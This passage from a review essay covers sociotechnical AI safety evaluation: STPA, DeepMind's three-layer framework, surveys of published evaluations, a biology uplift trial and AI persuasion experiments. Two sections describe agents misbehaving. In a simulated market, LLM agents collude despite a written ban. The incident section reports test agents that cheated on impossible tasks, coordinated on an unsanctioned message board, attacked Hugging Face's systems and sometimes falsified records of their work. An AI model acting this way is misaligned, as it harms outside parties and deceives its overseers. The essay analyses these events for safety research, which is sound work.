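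Results also depend on who does the analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author carried out all three analyses before her co-authors and outside experts checked them. Rismani and colleagues admit that analysts' values affect the outcome, and that a careless analyst can leave social factors out of the diagram. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. Simon Diemert and Jens Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, similarly warn that someone who applies STPA to software that changes its own behaviour may produce an inadequate analysis if they don't understand what safety means for such a system.

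The diagrams are limited too, because they represent every relationship as control and feedback. That describes a nurse managing a waiting list better than it describes two doctors discussing a diagnosis.

A more basic disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Everyone agrees that a plane should not crash, but Rismani and colleagues had to decide whether to include the loss of creativity and diversity among the harms of image generators. An artist and the company selling the software might answer differently. In Mylius's example, all six losses are the AI company's, including damage to its reputation and lower productivity. He notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses, such as harm to national security. Without them, an analyst could follow every step correctly and still ignore people outside the company. STPA makes such an omission easy to see because analysts write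 down the losses first, but it doesn't specify whose losses to include.

STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. The hospital's list might contain both a common error and one that would happen once in a century. Mylius replies that numerical estimates are unreliable anyway for severe events without precedent. That is a good reason not to invent probabilities, but the hospital would still need data or expert judgment from elsewhere to decide which problem to fix first.

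A completed analysis can also make people overconfident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart and colleagues (2026) use past disasters to argue that good test scores do not establish that a system is safe. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates one group from another, such as sick patients from healthy ones. They also criticise organisations that carry out risk management without checking whether it reduces risk. They mostly have audits and documentation of models in mind, but the same criticism would apply to an STPA that nobody acted on.

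Kroll and colleagues agree with the researchers who use STPA for advanced AI that safety is a property of whole systems, but they disagree about which systems deserve the most attention. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risks from hypothetical future systems, and think such questions distract from how harm arises in real ones. Barrett and colleagues use the same engineering tradition to study those future risks.

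One of the disasters they discuss shows that evidence of safety in one system may not apply to another. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX 8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Mylius suggests that AI companies could save money by reusing parts of an STPA for other products. Somebody would have to check that each assumption still held for the new product.

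Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind an analysis and watching for changes in them. At Moerdijk, that would have meant retesting the catalyst when its composition changed. The hospital might repeat its analysis whenever the supplier updated the model, managers cut a nursing post, or staff began using the assistant for patients it was not designed to assess.

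## Google DeepMind's three-layer evaluation framework

Researchers measure how often the problems listed in a hazard analysis occur by running *evaluations*, which test how an AI system performs or what effects it has. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and 11 colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that most safety evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) ignored the people who use it. They took from systems safety the idea that context determines whether a capability causes harm, and proposed evaluating AI at three layers, each of which takes in more of its surroundings.

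### What the layers measure

At the *capability* layer, evaluators study the AI system and its technical parts. They might count the false statements in its answers, search its training data for private information, or measure how much energy it uses.

At the *human interaction* layer, evaluators study the people who use the system or see its output. They ask whether the system works for those people, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it has side effects such as overreliance. This layer also covers the workers who label data for AI companies and may have to look at disturbing material.

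At the *systemic impact* layer, evaluators study the larger systems around the product, such as the job market, public trust in the news, or a river that cools a data centre. A system can be as small as one hospital's provision of care.

| Layer | Main methods | What the methods can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | People rating outputs; benchmarks (fixed tasks with known good answers); adversarial testing, or red teaming | Who uses the system, why, and what happens afterwards |
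| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments; user research; monitoring of real use | Effects too small to detect in a few dozen people, and effects on society |
| Systemic impact | Pilot studies and gradual releases; impact assessments; forecasts and simulations | Which product caused a change |

A capability evaluation of the triage assistant would compare its suggestions with patients' true condition. Someone evaluating human interaction would watch nurses use it, and might notice that they had stopped walking round the waiting room. Someone evaluating systemic impact might find that managers had cut nursing posts because they expected the software to do the work.

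Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance or treat them as stages. Evaluators can start work at every layer before a model exists by examining the training data, studying why people believe false stories, and looking at how earlier automation affected jobs. A developer who left systemic impact until last would learn about it when the product was hardest to change. Models and people also influence each other, because the opinions of the people who rate a model's outputs help shape the model.

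The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Suppose a tester tries to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot. If she records only whether she succeeded, she has measured a capability. If she also records how much time and skill it took, she has learned how hard it would be for a malicious user, which is a matter of human interaction.

### Misinformation at each layer

Evaluators can't measure misinformation directly, so they have to choose something observable to represent it, and they can choose badly. For example, researchers once tested language models for harmful stereotypes by measuring associations between pairs of words, but some of the pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless.

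Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main worked example. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The picture did this damage only because an AI system could produce it, people believed it, and journalists failed to check it.

At the capability layer, evaluators can test factual accuracy. TruthfulQA, for example, measures how often a language model repeats false claims it has learned from human writing. A poor score would show that the model often gives false answers to questions like those in the test, but not that anyone would be misled. Few people would believe a fake video of a cat scuba diving, while a real photograph with a false caption can deceive people. Accuracy tests also go out of date when knowledge changes, as it did during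 the Covid-19 pandemic.

Evaluators can measure how realistic an output looks and how politically sensitive its subject is. But critics have found that a common automatic score for realism matches human judgement poorly. Political sensitivity can also change with timing, since a fake video of police violence might do the most harm just before an election. Realism and sensitivity both depend on who sees the output and when, which a test of the system alone leaves out.

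At the human interaction layer, researchers can test whether people recognise false material and whether it changes their beliefs. In several studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite, AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Such results show that the material misled the participants in those settings, but not how often people encounter it in ordinary life or how long they believe it.

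Experiments of this kind can also show that a safety measure causes harm. For example, when some items are labelled as fake, people may trust the unlabelled ones more. A developer could miss this effect even after confirming that every label was correct.

At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or measure how much false synthetic material is circulating. A fall in trust doesn't reveal its own cause, since a political scandal could have the same effect as a flood of fake pictures. Comparisons between places give better evidence about causes. Researchers have compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. This comparison assumes that activity in those places would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

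Weidinger and colleagues also place tests of watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated) at the systemic layer. This placement seems doubtful, because checking whether a watermark survives cropping is a test of software. Learning about society would require measuring how much of the content people see is watermarked.

A hypothetical example shows why a good result at one layer cannot replace evaluation at the others. Assistant A rarely makes mistakes but always sounds certain. Assistant B makes more mistakes but shows its sources, so users catch most of its errors. B is also far more popular.

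| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers per 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of false answers that users believe | 80% | 20% |
| False answers believed, per 100 answers | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Answers per day | 1 million | 10 million |
| False answers believed per day | 16,000 | 100,000 |

A is safer on the capability test, B is safer once users' reactions are included, and A does less total damage because fewer people use it. Even the last row doesn't show whether the false beliefs matter or whether anyone corrects them.

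### The evaluations that existed in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues then reviewed the evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included an academic paper or online report if it contained an evaluation and reported results from a generative AI system. An evaluation could be either a set of inputs with a way of scoring the results, or the use of a method such as adversarial testing or a user study.

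The researchers coded each evaluation by layer, type of output and area of harm. The six areas were unfair representation and toxic content, misinformation, leaks of private or dangerous information, malicious use, harm to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

They found three gaps. The *context gap* was the shortage of evaluations beyond the capability layer. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a blog post about the review, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6 per cent of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1 per cent at the human interaction layer and 5.3 per cent at the systemic layer.

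The *multimodal gap* concerned types of output. Three quarters of the evaluations targeted text, four targeted audio, and none targeted video.

The *coverage gap* was that some harms had few evaluations or none, especially information leaks, harm to autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Even harms that were evaluated often had narrow coverage. Of 83 evaluations of unfair representation, 17 per cent dealt with binary gender and occupation, for instance whether a model associated nurses with women. Evaluators neglected religion, age and disability.

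The review depended on what one group of people knew. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, using academic databases, policy organisations' websites, developers' technical documents, citations and an open submission form. They found more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and reported the same three gaps.

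Rauh and colleagues broke the layers down by area of harm and gave no new overall share for each layer. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were more common for harm to autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harm than for other areas. Twenty-three per cent of representation evaluations dealt with gender and occupation. The paper appeared in October 2024, but its cut-off was only two months after the first review's, so both describe the field in 2023.

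The systemic share is small partly because of the rules for inclusion. Studies of earlier technologies did not count, and ChatGPT had been available for less than a year, so researchers had had little time to study generative AI's effects on society. Each evaluation also counted once, so a list of prompts written in a week had the same weight as a field study that took a year. The shares show which ready-made tests a developer could have found in 2023, but not how much effort researchers had put into each layer.

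### What developers reported by 2025

In the more recent *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) addressed a different question. They examined what developers and outsiders had published about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Their sample consisted of 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders.

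Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. For example, a developer who did not mention bias got 0, and one who wrote only "we check for bias" got 1. A result on a named benchmark with little explanation got 2, and a report detailed enough for readers to understand the result and put it in context got 3. On average, developers scored 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

This difference partly results from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, so the report scored 0 on every subject it left out. They included most outside papers because a search for evaluations of one of the seven subjects had found them, so those papers were unlikely to score 0 on that subject. The figures are evidence that outsiders who evaluate these subjects describe their work much more fully than developers do, but not that outsiders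 have examined the typical model thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues also found that most outside attention went to models from the United States and then China.

Even without that comparison, developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported in detail on bias for several early models, including Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Only 8 per cent of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

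Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. Others described practical obstacles, including too few researchers and a lack of meaningful tests for most of the seven subjects. Estimating emissions can require knowing a data centre's location, which some companies that rent out computing power refuse to disclose.

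A result may therefore be missing because nobody knows how to measure it, or because a company prefers not to publish it. The fall in environmental reporting looks more like reluctance, since developers had published this information a few years earlier. Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can reveal such motives but can't establish how common they are.

The study cannot show whether the context gap has narrowed since 2023. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality, so they left out most of what the human interaction and systemic layers cover. They also scored how much detail each report gave, not how good the evaluation was.

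### Sorting a system card from 2026

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic (2026) issued one in February for Claude Opus 4.6. The table sorts the kinds of safety evaluation listed in the card's abstract.

| Kind of evaluation | Layer | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Capability | No |
| User wellbeing | Capability | Yes |
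| Honesty | Capability | No |
| Agentic safety (behaviour when the model acts through tools) | Capability | No |
| Reward hacking, sabotage, and awareness of being tested | Capability | No |
| Model welfare | Capability | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Capability, perhaps partly human interaction | Yes |

An evaluation's layer depends on what the evaluators observe, so a test about user wellbeing does not necessarily evaluate human interaction. In its card for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes how the model responded to prompts about wellbeing. Evaluators who check whether a model replies sensibly to a message about self-harm are observing the model. To evaluate human interaction, they would have to find out how people felt or what they did after talking to it.

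A long test conversation in which a program plays the user belongs to the capability layer, because Weidinger and colleagues require human participants for the human interaction layer. In 2023 they thought simulated participants were too unproven to rely on. That judgement may need revising as simulations improve, but researchers would first have to compare simulated users with real ones.

Model welfare concerns possible harm to the model itself. Evaluators observe the model, which suggests that model welfare evaluations belong in the capability layer, but none of the framework's six areas of harm includes harm to an AI system.

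Tests for dangerous capabilities could belong to either the capability layer or the human interaction layer. If experts check whether a model can answer questions about making a weapon, they are measuring capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes controlled trials in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations before release, in which some participants have access to a model and others don't. Such a trial measures how much the model helps people, so it evaluates human interaction.

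No type of evaluation in the table is clearly systemic. Anthropic may still study its effects on society, since a company can publish economic research elsewhere, and one company's card cannot represent the industry. But a reader who relied on the card to judge the model's safety would learn mainly about the model itself rather than its effects on society.

In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This argument works better at the capability layer than at the other two, because it addresses dangers that grow with capability. It would be a poor guide to systemic impact, since a weaker but cheaper model could reach many more people and change more jobs.

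### Late effects and missing data

Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluators can measure a system's harm to society only after it is widely used. They connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about its effects. They recommend starting with forecasts, pilot studies and evidence from similar technologies, then repeating the evaluation throughout the product's life. Software suits this approach better than most technologies because developers can update it after release.

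The early methods also have weaknesses. A forecast might show that AI can do half of a translator's tasks without showing whether she will earn more or lose her job. A pilot study can mislead because effects change with scale. For example, a law firm that adopts an AI system before its rivals may win clients from them, but that advantage disappears once the rivals adopt one too.

Attributing an effect to one product is harder still. Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, such as a policy change that makes a system available in one region before another. But once most people use several chatbots, a fall in trust could be due to any of them or to none. A government might not need to know which product was responsible before acting, but a company deciding whether to withdraw its own product would need to know.

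Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. Companies that build models are mainly responsible for evaluating capabilities, and companies that turn models into products are mainly responsible for evaluating human interaction. Governments, researchers and civic groups are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact. Many AI companies both build models and sell products, so they are responsible for both the capability and human interaction layers.

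This division is sensible, but it assigns the hardest layer to people who often lack the data. A university economist, for example, cannot see how millions of people use a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues partly address this problem by saying that product developers, who have such data, should help evaluate systemic impact. Reuel and colleagues recommend requiring developers to disclose more, protecting companies that report problems in good faith, and giving outside evaluators money and access. The interviews suggest voluntary disclosure alone would not be enough, at least on subjects that could embarrass a company.

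### Who decides what to measure

Evaluators make value judgements when they choose which harm to assess, how to measure it and what score is safe enough. A rate of factual errors that is acceptable in a story-writing tool might be unacceptable in a news service.

These choices can spread without anyone reconsidering them. Researchers built the Winogender and WinoBias benchmarks for the narrow problem of how language models identify whom a word such as "she" refers to. Other researchers adopted them as general tests of bias, and developers of image generators then also measured bias through gender and occupation. This may help explain why so many evaluations in the two reviews concerned the same stereotype.

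Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators document their choices, involve the people a system may affect, and let legitimate bodies, such as democratic institutions, set important thresholds. They also warn that taking part takes people's time, and that collecting data on traits such as ethnicity may put them at risk. Documentation would have helped with the two benchmarks, because anyone reusing them could have seen their original purpose. It would not settle a disagreement between a company and its users about how many errors are too many, and the framework, like STPA, has no rule for whose view should prevail.

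### Citing the framework and following it

Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluations must be routine and have real consequences. Otherwise, a company could nominally apply all three layers by running some benchmarks, surveying 50 users, and commissioning a forecast about jobs, then release its product whatever the results. They say this requires well-staffed evaluation teams separate from the developers, and results that reach decision-makers in time. They also want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret, because developers tend to optimise for any score they know about, and the score then stops being a good measure of safety.

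The framework does not specify how much evidence each layer needs or which result should stop a release. Products differ too much for one standard to suit them all, but without any standard an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to follow the framework.

Researchers who cite the framework have also used it selectively. Rauh and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the original paper, used its layers to classify evaluations. Reuel and colleagues rejected its list of harms as too focused on model behaviour, although the list includes inequality and environmental damage. They then restricted their own study to what developers can often assess without knowing how people will use a model, so that they could compare many models on the same scale. The same convenience draws developers towards the capability layer.

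Reuel and colleagues compared 16 developers and gave Google's release reports the highest average score, 1.30 out of 3, but found that Google's reporting had become less detailed over time. The comparison excluded most effects on users and society, so it provides little evidence of whether Google evaluates its products at all three layers.

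## Experiments and incidents involving users and groups of AI agents

Most evaluations in the 2023 reviews measured an AI system by itself. Several studies from 2026 instead gave models to people, made AI agents compete with one another, or examined real use. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or placing orders, as well as answering questions. These studies cost far more than a benchmark, so their value depends on whether they found anything that testing the model alone would have missed.

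### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They often test for this by asking the model questions about laboratory work, and on several such benchmarks the best models outperform human experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do the laboratory work itself.

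Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

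The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order, so the difference is not evidence that the models hindered people.

Other results suggested that AI might help slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could just about be due to chance. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

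Benchmarks had suggested that the models would help more than they did, partly because experts write the benchmark questions. A novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. But the models also caused some of the trouble, often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials. A better benchmark could have found those errors without any participants. The trial shows that existing tests were a poor guide to how useful the models were to novices. It leaves open whether a better test of the models could have predicted the result.

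The trial was also too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. Newer models may help more, and people may get better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

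The wider study found less danger than the benchmarks had implied. Critics of the model-only view usually warn of the opposite error, that a model can pass its tests and still do harm in use.

### Persuasion by AI and by experts

Researchers need human participants to test whether a model's text changes minds, though a benchmark can count its arguments and check its facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute funded the experiments.

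In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

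AI moved opinions more than any group did, by 8.2 points more than ordinary people and 4.6 points more than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, those debaters still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI had been writing 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The lead therefore depended on how the researchers had deployed the model, and a company could remove it by changing its product, without retraining the model.

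The limited AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and across the experiments, conditions with more claims changed opinions more. Whether the claims were true seemed to matter little, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's lead comes from the volume of information it can deliver. This is plausible, but they changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell which mattered more. An AI that only equals a champion debater could still be very influential, because it can talk to thousands of people at once.

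The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The experiments do not show the effect of talking to a persuasive AI every day for a year, or whether AI could swing an election. Its effect on an election would depend on how many voters would discuss politics with a chatbot for 15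 minutes without being paid, a question for the systemic layer of DeepMind's framework.

### A market with two AI firms

Safety tests for agents have multiplied since 2023. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 of them and found that most use a sandbox, an artificial environment cut off from the real world. They also ranked 12 models on four of the benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The benchmarks covered different risks, so a model might be safer in one respect and more dangerous in another. A model's ranking as the safest on one benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect it to be the safest on another.

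Li and colleagues add that tests of single agents cannot predict risks such as collusion, one of the three failure modes that Hammond and colleagues identified. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied collusion in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until all the output sells.

In a simple example of collusion, two firms can each make products A and B. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the firms' combined output of it. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 52, and Firm 2's costs are reversed. (The price formula comes from an earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated. The costs are chosen to keep the numbers simple.) If each firm picks its most profitable output given what the other is making, both make some of each product. If they collude, each makes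 only the product it can make more cheaply and leaves the other market alone.

| | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 48 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its dearer product | 24 | 0 |
| Total output of each product | 72 | 60 |
| Price of each product | 64 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit | 1,440 | 1,800 |

When the firms divide the market, each gains 360 and buyers pay more for fewer goods. Either firm could earn another 162 in a single round by making 18 units of the other's product, which would cut its rival's profit by 540. But the rival could retaliate in the next round, and that prospect can lead both firms to stick to the division even if they never communicate.

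Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put AI agents in charge of two such firms over repeated rounds. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, some with two copies of the same model. The agents saw past prices, outputs and profits. In the first version, they had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, software monitored the firms' outputs and punished signs of collusion with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market.

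The researchers measured collusion in two ways. *Specialisation* is how unevenly a firm divides its output between products, calculated as the standard deviation of its outputs divided by their mean. In the example, it rises by 200 per cent, from 1/3 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which rises by 80 per cent, from 5/9 to 1. The researchers combined the two measures in a scale from 0 to 4. They rated a run as severe, the top level, if specialisation was more than 150 per cent above the competitive level (as in the example), if concentration was more than 80 per cent above it, or if specialisation was more than 100 per cent above it and concentration more than 50 per cent.

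| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average level (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Each row covers 90 runs. The written ban made no reliable difference overall, although its effect varied with the model. The average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties reduced the average level in all six pairings.

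The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable, which requires pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of being caught, S is the cost of the punishment and Δπ is the gain from colluding. An unenforced ban carries no expected penalty, so it does not remove the incentive to collude. In the example the gain is 360, so if the software catches the firms half the time, the punishment must cost them at least 720. A fine of 35 per cent of their profit (630) would be too small, but 75 per cent (1,350) would be enough.

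This is good evidence that enforced rules changed what the agents did. It is weaker evidence that buyers would benefit, because the software punished specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure success, and both can occur without high prices. In the earlier experiment, agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In the example above, this would put 85 units of each product on sale at 57.50, well below the competitive price of 64. Each firm would earn slightly less than by competing, but the result would still count as severe collusion on the scale.

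Total profits were 16 per cent lower with enforced penalties than with no rules, but the fines may explain part of that, so prices would have been a better measure. Real markets also have more than two firms, and new firms can enter. The experiment is still a small test of the controlled markets that Tomašev and his co-authors proposed, and it supports their view that the rules around agents can matter more than the instructions given to them.

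### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They can rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him has severe potential to distort his view of reality.

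Claude Haiku 4.5 removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
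| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but the first would produce 76,000 cases a day across 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, and regretted it immediately.

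A test with an invented deluded user could have shown whether the model flattered him, but not that real users often sought this validation and built on it. It also would not have shown that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. These ratings are a problem if developers train models to earn users' approval, as in Oberman's mathematical model of an adviser who gains by making people dependent.

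In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any model, though its timing matches the release of two new Claude models. The kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The severe rates depend heavily on the rating model. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. If 1 per cent of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in 20 of those as severe, that error alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05 per cent, two thirds of the figure for distorted beliefs. Other errors lower the rates. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people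 who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these users would have done better by asking a friend, searching the web or keeping their worries to themselves. It also examines one conversation at a time, so it is only weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. Someone could lose all influence over society while holding accurate beliefs and acting on her own values.

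### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and could remove confidential details from their report.

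OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not realised, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they found traces of other agents in a software repository they all used, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark was scored.

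The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the group useful information. METR judged that the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A test of one agent in a properly sealed environment would have missed what the group could do, but it might still have revealed a warning sign, because the agents were trying to cheat before they found one another. A tester could have checked for cheating by giving one agent an impossible task.

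### A failure of the system or of the models?

On one reading, the system around the models failed. The separation between agents depended on a repository that, as METR understood it, was never designed to keep its users apart. The impossible tasks left some agents with no honest way to succeed. The agents also misunderstood the scoring. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they did not rely on this because they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In STAMP terms, the agents had a wrong process model, which led to the search for clues that took them to Hugging Face. The attack continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Better isolation or a check for broken tasks might have prevented all of this, whatever the models were inclined to do.

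The other reading is that the models were at fault. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined in to help the group cheat. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the board took part. At least one declined because it considered the plan malicious, so weak safeguards did not force the agents to take part. An agent that reported its task as impossible and stopped would have harmed nobody. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent did so, apparently only in small tests.

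Both readings fit the facts METR established, so METR could not decide between them. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Experiments with imitation targets could help distinguish between the readings by varying the models and their surroundings separately.

| Experiment | Result if the system was mainly at fault | Result if the models were mainly at fault |
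|---|---|---|
| Different models in the original environment | Similar attacks | Few or no attacks |
| The same models with the same flaws, but only solvable tasks | Few or no attacks | Attacks wherever cheating is easier than solving the task |
| The same models with the same flaws, but a clear way to report a broken task | Agents report it and stop | Many agents attack anyway |

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If training rewarded agents for cheating together, the models' disposition to do so would be real, but an organisational failure would have produced it.

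The experiments might also show that attacks happen only when these models run in environments with these flaws. Fixing either the models or the environment would then have prevented this incident, but each fix would help in different future cases. Better isolation would help contain future models with the same tendencies, and better-disposed models would be safer in other badly built environments. The experiments would be hard to run for now because METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

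## What counts of published papers show about the field

Trials and incident reports can show that tests of a single model miss something, but they can't show how many safety researchers study anything beyond the model. Several teams have tried to describe the field by counting its papers. None set out to measure sociotechnical research, so readers have to infer its share from categories designed for other purposes.

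### One pile of papers, two answers

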